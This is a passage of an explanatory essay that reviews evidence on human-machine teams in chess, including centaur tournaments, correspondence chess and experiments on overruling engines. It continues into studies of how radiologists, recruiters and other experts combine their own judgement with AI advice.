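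The freestyle teams matched Stockfish's choices more often. They had 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100, where an even split would give 5, 25 and 50. On both measures of lost value, though, they fell slightly short of an even split because the engines in the CEGT matches made much smaller errors than those in other computer events.

The measures of lost value are a better guide to playing strength than counts of moves that match an engine's choice, which treat a harmless second-best move the same as a blunder. A team that plays the move most of its engines agree on might also match another engine more often without playing any better.

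The engines in the CEGT matches had 120 minutes for the first 40 moves, compared with 70 minutes in the fastest freestyle events and 110 in the slowest, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the freestyle teams. On the other hand, Regan included all the PAL/CSS tournaments, so Hydra's games as Zorchamp presumably count as freestyle.

Regan discusses several biases in his study. In a 2010 version, he used the engine Rybka 3 to judge the moves. Many freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka, and a related engine might favour their moves, so he redid the study with Stockfish, which existed in those years only as an ancestor called Glaurung. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, less than the players had, but he argues that a weaker judge can still detect differences in quality. When he added computer events from the five years after the last PAL/CSS tournament,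 the newer programs biased the comparison against freestyle. The teams still led on matching moves and came close to parity on the other two measures.

The study suggests that freestyle teams of that period could keep up with engines that had more time. It doesn't establish that the people improved on their own engines, because nobody recorded what each team's engines would have played alone.

By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen found it hard to see any major advantage for centaurs, but in 2017 Kasparov still maintained that a centaur with a suitable operator could beat the top machines. That year the engine Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur, Thomas A. Anderson of Germany, came third. A single event is weak evidence for favouring engines, just as ZackS's win was weak evidence for favouring amateurs. But engines kept improving afterwards,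 much faster than people did.

### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested whether people who play chess well alone also do well with an engine, as would be expected if ordinary chess skill helped in centaur games. They followed the same people across three formats. In conventional games, people played without help. In centaur games, they could consult an engine at any time. In engine games, the engine chose every move, but a person had selected it, adjusted its settings and prepared its opening files.

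In 2017 the researchers collected data on every official centaur and engine tournament held until then. They identified the players, tracing many aliases, and kept those who belonged to FIDE, the world chess federation. They then added these players' conventional tournament games since 2000. The resulting dataset covered 112 players from 39 national federations in 3,281 tournaments. The players' Elo ratings averaged slightly above 1,800, an ordinary club level, while the engines' averaged 3,155.

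| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length in half-moves | 80 | 100 | 140 |

In conventional games, a player whose rating was one standard deviation (183 points) higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose, with the opponent's rating held constant. In centaur games, the same difference had no detectable effect on winning and reduced the chance of losing by only about 2 percentage points. In engine games, the researchers found no effect on either.

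They also judged individual moves with Stockfish 10, an engine released after the games were played. Exceptionally good moves occurred 0.42 times as often in centaur games as in conventional games, and exceptionally bad moves 0.16 times as often. The engines had prevented most blunders, which also removed most of the chances to punish them.

The engine's rating did not predict the result either. Players had little reason to bring a weak engine, since several of the best were free and the others cost about $60, so this finding does not show that a weak engine would have done as well.

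A player's earlier record in the same format did predict results. The researchers turned this record into a rating of skill with engines. A rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. In engine games, it lowered the chance of losing by 8.4%, according to the paper. The 8.4% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own estimate of 0.037 per rating point, which would give 73% over a standard deviation of 19.6 points.

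Using past results to predict future results may seem circular, so the researchers also counted how many different engines each player had used before. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. Having played many centaur or engine games did not help by itself.

The researchers conclude that skill with engines is unrelated to ordinary chess skill, or even negatively related to it. The evidence for no relationship is fairly good in centaur games, where a Bayesian test also supported it. The evidence for a negative relationship is weak, since it comes from 84 engine games and has a *p*-value of 0.063, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The regression also compares each player with the same player at other times, so it can suggest that people got worse with engines as their own ratings rose, but not that grandmasters are worse with engines than amateurs.

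Strong players might also have avoided centaur chess, which would hide the value of their skill. The centaur players in the sample had an average rating of 2,462 in 2005, close to the 2,487 of their conventional counterparts, but by 2014 their average had fallen to 1,928. Krakowski and colleagues reran the analysis on 2005 to 2008 alone and got the same result. They infer that strong players left because their skill no longer gave them an advantage.

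The winners' backgrounds fit this account. The researchers found information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering and worked in those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and these averaged 1,994, just below the level that the US Chess Federation calls "expert". What exactly these people did better is unclear. The researchers searched extensively but found no source that explains how people add value in engine tournaments. Players may have kept their settings secret.

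Krakowski and colleagues compare centaurs with other centaurs, so their results don't show whether a centaur beats the engine alone. Players with a lasting skill at using engines might be finding good ideas for the engine to check, or they might mostly be accepting the engine's moves. In the second case, the best centaurs would be those who weakened the engine's play least. Simulated teams and experiments with engine advice can distinguish these possibilities better than tournament records can.

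### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players are at home and have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) cannot police engine use under these conditions and allows it. A typical limit is 50 days for ten moves, so a person has far more time to contribute than in freestyle chess. If people can still add something to a modern engine, one would expect to see it in correspondence chess.

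At the top level, almost every game is now a draw.

| World championship final | Games finished | Draws | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 136 | 119 | 17 |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 136 | 126 | 10 |
| 34th (from December 2024) | about 57 of 105 | all | 0 |

Even the few wins mostly had little to do with chess. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on Chess.com, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final. The Spectator reports that he seems to have forfeited them, since they stopped abruptly in satisfactory positions. The American Jon Edwards took the title on tie-break with two wins. One was against this player, and the other followed a blunder that was probably a slip in entering the move. The Spectator counts one ordinary win among the 120 games that did not involve the player with 13 losses.

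No game in the 33rd final was won through play. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records that all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion. The ten players who received those wins drew all their other games and shared the title. The other six drew every game, including those against Dronov, and finished half a point behind.

A year later, the next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) gave the 34th final as 54% complete, "unfortunately all in draws!" With 15 players, that is about 57 games. The true rate of wins could still be up to about 5%, and the games that finish first are probably the quietest, but nothing suggests that the trend is about to reverse. Other tournaments also have many draws. In August 2025, ICCF (2025) listed another tournament in which 13 players had shared first place, and *Not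 all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws at around 98% in many events.

Organisers are looking for ways to produce winners. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, set up a 13-player tournament that began in November 2025 and uses a scoring system devised by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win earns 5 points to 0. A draw earns 3 to 1 if one side has more material at the end, and 2 to 2 otherwise. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, Jef Kaan describes another experiment that starts games from set openings like those in engine championships. Without them, he writes, all the games would be draws. The federation's rules committee also discussed a separate division without engines, but ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director* lists it among the ideas that did not win a majority.

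Players disagree about whether they still contribute anything. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) writes that his new opening moves and long manoeuvres were "computer checked but human inspired and directed", and he denies that the best computers simply won. He thinks engines are weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked, especially as the opening turns into the middlegame.

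In his game against Sergey Osipov, for example, Edwards wanted to force Osipov to advance one pawn by one square, while avoiding the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The manoeuvre took him 38 moves, and he believes no computer would have found it. This is plausible, since 38 moves is 76 half-moves, much further than an engine can search in full. But the game still ended in a draw after 119 moves. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards stresses how difficult winning at the highest level has become.

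Sceptics think the human players are now superfluous. One reader commenting on Nickel's article argued that correspondence chess is no longer needed because engine championships produce the same games without them.

The draws do not show whether Edwards adds anything to his engine's play. Even if he finds plans that his engine would miss, and these might improve his position, every game will still be drawn if his opponent's engine can defend against them, just as it would be if he copied his engine's moves. Measuring his contribution would require many games between Edwards, using his whole set-up, and the same engine running on the same hardware with nobody directing it. Even then, a difference might not appear unless the games started from unbalanced positions.

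The sceptics are nearly right about the results of games, though. A top correspondence player may spend thousands of hours on a final and gain half a point or nothing. Edwards spent that long trying to win a single game. Still, entries for the preliminary round of the world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026.

### Preparing for a human opponent

Most competitive chess is still between two people, who are not allowed to consult an engine during the game but use engines heavily to prepare. Kasparov observed that this had produced players "almost as free of dogma as the machines with which they train", who judge a move more by whether it works than by whether it looks right.

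An engine evaluates a move by assuming that both sides will play well afterwards. A grandmaster preparing for a particular opponent wants to know what that person is likely to do. The move with the highest evaluation may lead to a position that any strong player can defend, while another that is objectively equal may set the opponent a series of hard problems. Grandmasters therefore often look for lines that the engine rates as sound and that people find difficult to meet.

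White can sometimes score better with a move that the engine ranks lower. Suppose the higher-ranked move keeps a small advantage and scores 60% on average, while the lower-ranked move leads to an equal position in which Black has to find the only good reply four times in a row. If a strong player finds each reply with a probability of 80%, the chance of finding all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If Black draws by finding all four and loses otherwise, White scores 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.59 × 1, or about 80%, with the lower-ranked move.

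That is the score against an opponent who has never seen the line. One who has studied it will play all four replies from memory, and White will score only 50%. If *q* is the chance that the opponent knows the line, White's average score with the second move is

0.5*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*)

and this is more than 60% as long as *q* is below about two thirds. The engine can't supply *q* from the position. It depends on what the opponent has played before, who helps with the opponent's preparation, and whether anybody has used the line recently. The 80% is also an estimate about people, though a program trained on human games could help with it.

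The grandmaster also has to remember the analysis, and it has to be right. In a 2004 world championship game, Peter Leko refuted a line at the board that his opponent had prepared with a computer.

A correspondence player would gain nothing from the second move in the example, because the opponent's engine would find all four replies. Against a person without an engine, it is the better choice unless that person is likely to know the line. In over-the-board chess, the choice of move therefore depends partly on the opponent as well as on the position.

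## Knowing when to check and when to overrule the machine

A grandmaster has good reason to overrule a chess engine's top move when a particular opponent will struggle against a different one. Without such a reason, overruling a modern engine usually leads to a worse move. Override skill is the ability to spot the few cases where an alternative is better than the machine's answer.

How much skill a person needs depends on how rare those cases are. Take all the decisions on which a person and a machine disagree, and let *q* be the share in which the person's alternative is better. The person overrules the machine in a share *h* of those cases and, mistakenly, in a share *f* of the others. If a correct override gains *G* on average and a mistaken one loses *C*, overruling improves the results when

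*qhG* > (1 − *q*)*fC*

Suppose the person's alternative is better in 20 of 1,000 disagreements. The person catches 16 of the 20 but also overrules the machine in 5% of the other 980, making 49 mistakes. If gains and losses are the same size, accepting the machine's answer every time would have been better. To break even, the person would have to cut the rate of mistaken overrides from 5% to 1.6%. But if each correct override gains four times as much as a mistaken one loses, the 16 correct overrides outweigh the 49 mistakes.

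Being good at the task does not guarantee a high *h* or a low *f*. Suppose an engine finds the right move in 950 of 1,000 positions. A strong player who would find it in 900 and always trusts her own choice scores 900. A weaker player would find it in only 700, but he knows that the engine often picks the wrong move in a certain type of locked position. In the 40 positions of this type, the engine is right in 10 and he is right in 32. If he overrules the engine only in these positions, he scores 950 − 10 + 32 = 972.

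These numbers are invented. Centaur chess tournaments hint at a similar separation, since players' ordinary ratings barely predicted their results, but the records don't show which moves the players changed.

### Choosing between two chess programs

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, isolated the skill of overruling a teammate by pairing two chess programs, Maia and Leela. Maia learned only from human games and predicts what a person would play. It matches people's moves a little over half the time, and the version in the experiment plays like a strong amateur with a rating of 1900. Leela is a neural network that learned entirely by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead.

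When Maia and Leela proposed the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between the two moves. The team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, one as White and one as Black from each of 500 opening positions. A win counted as 1 point and a draw as 0.5.

Shoresh and Loewenstein compared several managers. One, the chess expert, was a newer version of Stockfish that evaluated both proposed moves and chose the one it rated higher. Another was a network that started with no knowledge of chess and chose between the partners based on the position, without seeing their proposed moves. To train it, the researchers took positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, played the game out from each proposal and used the results as feedback.

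They also built an approximate oracle to estimate how much a manager could gain. It simulated the rest of the game after each proposal, using the opponent's real replies, and picked the move that led to the better result.

| Who chooses the move | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 |
| Expert manager, best result with deeper search | 0.501 |
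| Manager trained only on outcomes | 0.5435 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.799 |

Choosing at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's. Both realistic managers led their teams to beat either partner alone. The best expert manager captured about a quarter of the oracle's gain over Maia, and the manager trained on outcomes captured 36%.

The oracle's score overstates what a person could realistically achieve, because the oracle has advance access to the opponent's replies. The oracle is also only approximate, so a perfect one could score higher.

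### Why more expertise stopped helping

The highest score the expert manager's team reached had little to do with the manager's chess skill. At its deepest search, 15 half-moves, the manager would have scored 0.942 playing the games itself. But when it could only choose between Maia's and Leela's moves, its team never scored above 0.501.

Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge", which makes it hard for knowledgeable people to allow for what others don't know. The expert rates a move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela will play the rest. Suppose one of them proposes a sacrifice that wins if three exact moves follow. The expert would find all three, so it rates the sacrifice as winning. If the team has a 70% chance of finding each move, it finds all three only 34% of the time, and it may lose otherwise. A quiet move that gives the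 team an average score of 0.6 would be better. The manager trained on outcomes could learn this, because its feedback came from games the team had played out.

A second group has tested the same idea on people. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict both how a player of a given rating would move and how the game would end. They write *V*(*s*) for the player's expected score in position *s*, and *Q*(*s*,*a*) for the expected score if someone makes move *a* for the player, who then carries on alone. The benefit of stepping in is

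Δ(*s*,*a*) = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*)

and the best single piece of help is the move that makes Δ largest. This may differ from the engine's top choice, which assumes perfect play afterwards. In simulations with one intervention per game, the move chosen this way beat Stockfish's choice by more than 2% for players rated 800 and by about 0.3% for players rated 2400.

Narayanan and colleagues then had 20 people play 600 fast games, each starting just after a move made on the player's behalf. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after a move that suited them than after Stockfish's move, by more than 35% in the weakest group. The choice of move made no difference in the strongest group, although the model had predicted a gap of over 20%. The researchers picked positions where they expected large differences, so the typical benefit is much smaller.

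An amateur may therefore be right to play a simpler move instead of an engine's brilliant sacrifice, even though an engine would mark that move as an error. This applies only when the amateur has to play on without help. In the simulations, players rated 800 did better with the simpler advice even if they received help on up to half their moves. For players rated 2400, Stockfish's choice was better once they received help on more than about 5% of moves.

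Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment shows that strength at a task isn't enough for skill at overruling others' choices. It doesn't show that people can do without that strength, or that novices make better supervisors than experts, because its expert was an engine and no people took part. Anyone who had a manager capable of scoring 0.942 would let it play instead of the team. A person supervising a modern engine, by contrast, is weaker at chess than the program whose moves they are judging.

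The trained manager also seems to have learned some chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein measured how much weight it gave to each square and found that it concentrated on pieces, especially those under attack, although they had not given it the rules for how pieces move. It gave no extra weight to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's proposals. This is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that the manager learned where each partner was reliable instead of working out which move was better.

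What it had learned was hard to put into words. On average, it chose Maia later in the game and when the team was further ahead in material, but none of the 15 simple features the researchers examined separated the two choices well. A network using all 15 scored 0.47, which still beat Maia alone. A simple weighted sum of the features chose the same partner every time. A supervisor with a short checklist of positions in which to distrust the engine would presumably have done no better.

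### When one partner is much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein next kept Maia unchanged and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela. They strengthened the opponent each time so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5.

With the first of these, both managers still did slightly better than Leela alone, and this time the expert gained more than the manager trained on outcomes. With the two stronger versions, neither manager produced synergy. The oracle made considerable gains even with the strongest Leela.

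The oracle rarely chose Maia's move. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker partner had only a few valuable contributions to make, but that each mattered a great deal. As the stronger partner improves, *q* falls. If it drops from 2% to 0.2% in the earlier example, a person who still catches 80% of the machine's errors makes 1.6 correct overrides per 1,000 disagreements. With equal stakes, overriding then helps only if the person wrongly overrides the machine in fewer than about one in 600 disagreements.

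Rare errors are also hard to learn from. At *q* = 0.2%, 1,000 disagreements include only two cases in which Maia was right, too few for a manager to work out what they have in common. Because the data are so imbalanced, a manager that always trusts Leela looks almost perfect.

This gives some support to Ciancarini and Pareschi's view that human intervention does more harm than good once the machine is much stronger. The problem was that nobody could tell when the human-like program had something to contribute, even though it sometimes did.

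### Receiving the move or only a warning

Maia and Leela's managers knew when they had to decide because the programs had just disagreed. But people often have to notice without help that a moment deserves more thought. *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of noticing such moments.

About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official titles, each played full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI tool showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged those moments as important and left the player to find the move. In the rest, the player had no help.

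Players did better when they were shown the best move or given a warning than when they got no help. Seeing the best move improved play at that moment more than a warning did, but players who had seen it made more mistakes and took longer to decide once they were on their own again. A warning made players slow down and think, and their later moves improved as well.

The researchers call the later decline the "uncharted waters" effect. They think players who accept a move without analysing it are unprepared for the position it leads to. In their summary for INSEAD Knowledge, *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, one participant admits, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

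Laziness may be only part of the explanation. Narayanan and colleagues' participants never chose the first move in games where they received help, yet the weaker ones did worse after Stockfish's move than after the simpler one. This suggests that the best move can also lead to positions too hard for the player, however carefully they think. Comparing players who saw the best move with players who found it after a warning would help separate the two causes, although those who found it are likely to be stronger.

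Chess experts who were only warned that a position was critical got over 70% of the benefit of being shown the move. Less experienced players gained less from warnings. Finding a good move in a critical position takes chess skill, and experts can often find one when they know it is there. Much of what they lacked was knowing when to look. The summary in INSEAD Knowledge gives no figures for the other effects, so it is hard to judge how much warnings improved results.

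The program that warned players of critical moments in this experiment could also find the right move. That is usually true of any AI that flags such moments reliably in chess, so the choice between giving a warning and giving a move is about keeping the player alert. In work where the AI makes the mistakes, its warnings are least trustworthy where an expert would need them. The advice in this experiment was also highly accurate, so players who saw a move had no need to overrule it. The experiment shows the value of knowing when to think, but it does not measure how well people detect bad advice.

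### Keeping one's own answer

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, did include bad advice. In summer 2023, they asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to evaluate positions from past games. For each position, players chose one of four answers, based on who stood better and whether the advantage was slight or large. They then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own.

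The advisers were people. One was an International Master, rated 2335, higher than any participant, who got 75% of the positions right. The other was a casual player who got 15% right, worse than guessing. Some participants knew which adviser they had, while others knew only that it was equally likely to be either.

| | Lower-rated half | Higher-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the master's advice | 32.9% | 41.2% |
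| Correct after it | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| Further points available from a simple rule | 30.0 | 22.0 |

The simple rule was to follow an adviser who is more accurate overall than oneself. The weaker and stronger halves of the players each gained 9.6 percentage points from the master's advice, but both could have gained much more from it, especially the weaker half. This comparison is exploratory because Bouacida and colleagues devised it after seeing how rarely people took advice.

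When the weaker players disagreed with an adviser they knew to be the master, they kept their own answer 47% of the time, compared with 53% for the stronger players, but they had more wrong answers to correct. In another 12% of disagreements, they moved part of the way towards the master's answer, which the stronger players seldom did. With only four possible answers, such a compromise is wrong whenever the master is right.

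Participants who didn't know which adviser they had could also have gained. The two advisers were right 45% of the time on average, which is better than the average for either the weaker or the stronger half of the players. Yet when they disagreed with the adviser, the weaker players kept their own answer 64% of the time and the stronger players 80%. The researchers found no evidence that these players could tell good advice from bad by looking at the answers. The difficulty of a position also had no significant effect on whether they followed the advice.

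Someone who can't tell which of an adviser's answers are wrong should rely on the adviser's overall record. A player who is right 33% of the time should therefore accept every answer from an adviser who is right 75% of the time, even though a quarter of those answers are wrong. Overruling the adviser is worthwhile only when the player has evidence about the particular answer, such as knowing that the adviser often misjudges locked positions.

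People may treat a machine's advice differently. Bouacida and colleagues did not use an engine as the adviser because chess players regard engine analysis as the gold standard, so participants might well have followed it far more readily. But radiologists gave too little weight to an AI that, on its own, outperformed about three quarters of them, according to MIT IDE.

### Thinking longest where it helps most

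Chess players on a clock must decide how long to think about each move, and online servers record the time they take. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed 12.49 million games from 2019 to find out whether players spend their time on the moves where thinking helps most.

To measure the benefit of thinking, they compared the move that Stockfish prefers after a minimal search with the move it prefers after searching 15 half-moves. The benefit is

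Δ*U* = *U*(move after long search) − *U*(move after short search)

where *U* is the player's chance of winning, as the long search estimates it. If both searches choose the same move, thinking gains nothing and Δ*U* is zero. If the short search grabs a pawn and the long search finds that this allows a winning attack, Δ*U* is large.

Players thought longer where Δ*U* was larger, in all 11 time limits the researchers examined. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, players spent on average about 0.67 seconds more per move in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds more in ten-minute games, roughly 1% of their starting time in both cases. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, though Russek and colleagues describe the difference as modest. Knowing where to think seems to improve with expertise, but much less than the ability to find good moves.

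A player can't know Δ*U* before thinking, because that would require knowing the result. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit. They treated the true value of each of five candidate moves as uncertain and averaged the benefit over the possible values. The expected benefit is high when several moves look about equally good and closer study could change their ranking. It predicted thinking times better than Δ*U* did. Even when the long search only confirmed the first choice, players took longer if the search could easily have favored a different move.

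By the same reasoning, checking a machine's answer may be a good use of time even when the answer turns out to be right, so an expert who finds errors in only one check out of ten isn't necessarily checking too much.

Thinking also has a cost, since a player whose clock runs out loses. Let *V*(*T*,*U*) be the chance of winning with *T* seconds left and a position worth *U*. Spending *t* seconds to improve the position by Δ*U* is worthwhile as long as

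*V*(*T* − *t*, *U* + Δ*U*) ≥ *V*(*T*, *U*)

Russek and colleagues estimated *V* from the outcomes of real games. Each second matters more as the clock runs down, so the rule recommends faster moves late in the game. Real players adjusted less to the time remaining than the rule recommends, and they moved fastest near the beginning and the end. Some of the early speed probably comes from memorised openings.

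The players in this study had no engine to consult. They were making decisions about their own thinking, so the results apply only indirectly to checking someone else's answer. A short engine search is also a crude stand-in for a person's first impression, but the researchers got consistent results when they repeated the analysis with a program that imitates weaker players.

### Dividing limited time between checks

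Suppose an expert has ten AI answers and an hour to check them. On average one answer is wrong, and each check takes 20 minutes. If the expert picks three answers at random, they will include 0.3 wrong answers on average. If the expert can pick three that each have a 30% chance of being wrong, the average rises to 0.9. It would also rise to 0.9 if the expert still picked at random but checked three times as fast.

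An expert with limited time to check answers should consider how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is. The expert should check an answer with a 5% chance of being wrong before one with a 30% chance if the first answer's errors would do ten times as much harm and the checks are equally quick and thorough. When some checks take longer than others, the expert should start with those that prevent the most expected harm per minute.

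When answers arrive one at a time, the expert has to decide whether to check each one before seeing the next. Narayanan and colleagues describe the same difficulty for an assistant that may help a player only once per game. The assistant may waste its one chance on a minor error if it steps in early, or miss the best moment if it waits too long. A sensible rule is to check an answer only when the expected benefit of checking exceeds a threshold. The threshold should rise when time is short and fall when there is plenty left.

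Shoresh and Loewenstein warn that neural networks' confidence scores are often poorly calibrated, so answers given with 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time. Scores from different kinds of systems also aren't comparable. The two researchers propose a "relative advantage score" that estimates which member of a team to trust in a given situation. Their trained manager does something similar, but only for the pair of programs and the opponent used in its training. People who learn where one version of an AI tends to fail may likewise have to start again when its developer replaces it.

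Chess makes it unusually easy to learn when to overrule a machine and to measure that skill. Shoresh and Loewenstein could play out both moves in every disagreement, which gave the manager the result of the move it had rejected as well as the one it had chosen. A loan officer who overrules a recommendation to approve an application never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. Without that information, an officer who is too suspicious of the machine may go on thinking that each override was right.

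Chess players also agree on what counts as a good result. When an engineer would choose a different stiffness for a floor beam than the one a design program produces, more experience with the program's errors won't settle which to use, because that choice is the client's.

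## Whether an expert's second look improves the result

Doctors, recruiters and loan officers who use AI typically see its answer and then make the final decision themselves. Researchers have often tested whether this works better than leaving the decision to either one alone. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, the person decided after seeing the AI's output. Many participants were students or online workers, but the type of participant made no significant difference to the results.

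To compare experiments with different scales, they converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| How the combination compares | Pooled *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
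| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two was stronger alone. People who were better than the AI improved further with its help, while those who were worse than the AI lowered its results. As AI improves, people will lower its results on more tasks unless they change how they use it.

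The gain for creating content is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but it differs significantly from the loss for choosing between options. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that when a person and an AI write a text or make an image together, the person can supply the idea and the AI the routine detail, so each does what it does best. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

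These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so the AI in them is several generations old. A 2026 collection of generative AI experiments by the same researchers showed the same pattern on average. Other recent work helps explain why people who review a good AI's answers often make them worse.

### Ignoring evidence and counting it twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. In some cases the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each condition.

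The researchers compared the answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. Some participants assessed the same patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the AI's earlier predictions. This let the researchers measure how seeing a prediction changed a radiologist's estimate for the same patient.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy by about 4%. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided estimate would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so the radiologists had information that the AI lacked.

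Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors in how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own.

An expert who reviews an AI's prediction could count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 9. A shadow on the X-ray is six times as common in patients who have the condition as in those who don't, so a radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the odds to 6 to 9, or 40%. The AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, is also 40%. It adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as an independent opinion multiplies the odds by six again and gets 36 to 9, or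 80%.

The other error is giving the AI's evidence too little weight. The researchers modelled a radiologist's estimate as

log odds with AI = *b* × log(AI's evidence) + *d* × log odds alone

where the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should change the odds. Someone who combined the two correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only what the AI adds. The model that fitted best had radiologists treating the AI as independent, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88.

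With these weights, the radiologist in the example reaches 53%. The low weight on the AI removes much of the double counting, but the estimate is still too high and has risen above one half. Suppose instead that a radiologist estimates 30%, and the AI's prediction reflects an overlooked finding that should multiply the odds by 20. The correct estimate is then 90%, but the same weights give only 51%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help with the overlooked finding but make the double counting worse. They would need to know which parts of the image the prediction depends on, which a single probability doesn't show.

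The researchers had not registered the comparison of models in advance. The AI's effect also varied between radiologists, and 48% of them improved with it. The marking standard is open to question because it consists of other radiologists' opinions, so the AI would lose marks if it was right where most of the five experts were wrong. But the main results held under several other standards, including one limited to cases where the experts' verdict was clear.

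### Accepting bad advice and easing off

People can also trust an AI too much. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) re-examines an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI was right 85% of the time, although its real accuracy was around 60%. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than those who didn't.

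The researchers tried to reduce this over-reliance, for example by giving workers more time when the AI's confidence was low. Collins points out that measures which made workers follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. He also objects to calling their behaviour a bias, because they had good reason to follow an AI that was supposedly right 85% of the time. His objection seems fair, since the experiment shows the harm a false accuracy figure can do more than a flaw in the workers' reasoning.

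Collins thinks people more often depart too far from good advice. Using data from a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, he compared a statistical model's forecasts with the same forecasts after people had adjusted them. Small adjustments made no difference on average. When people could change ten forecasts as they liked, they made those forecasts worse.

A person's effort may also fall as the AI gets better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability, which the CVs did not show directly. Some had an AI that was right 85% of the time, some had one that was right 75% of the time, and the rest had none. According to a summary by Ethan Mollick, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV and followed its recommendations blindly, which Dell'Acqua called "falling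 asleep at the wheel".

| Recruiters' AI | AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The recruiters' accuracy figures come from Collins's reading of the working paper, and they don't fit the metaphor well. Recruiters who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have scored 85%, so to end up at 74.4% they must have changed right answers to wrong ones in at least 10.6% of cases. But recruiters can make less effort and still overrule the AI, because someone who only skims a CV may reject the recommendation on a first impression.

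Collins doubts that the difference between the two AI groups would replicate. Their accuracies were almost equal. The recruiters with the weaker AI did significantly better only on a measure that took their confidence into account, and that result was barely significant. One group also read that its AI's past performance was "very good", while the other read, in effect, that it was merely good, so the wording might have caused the difference. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. If those hold up, an employer that installs a better AI can't assume that its staff will check the output as carefully as before.

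### Showing less of the AI's answer

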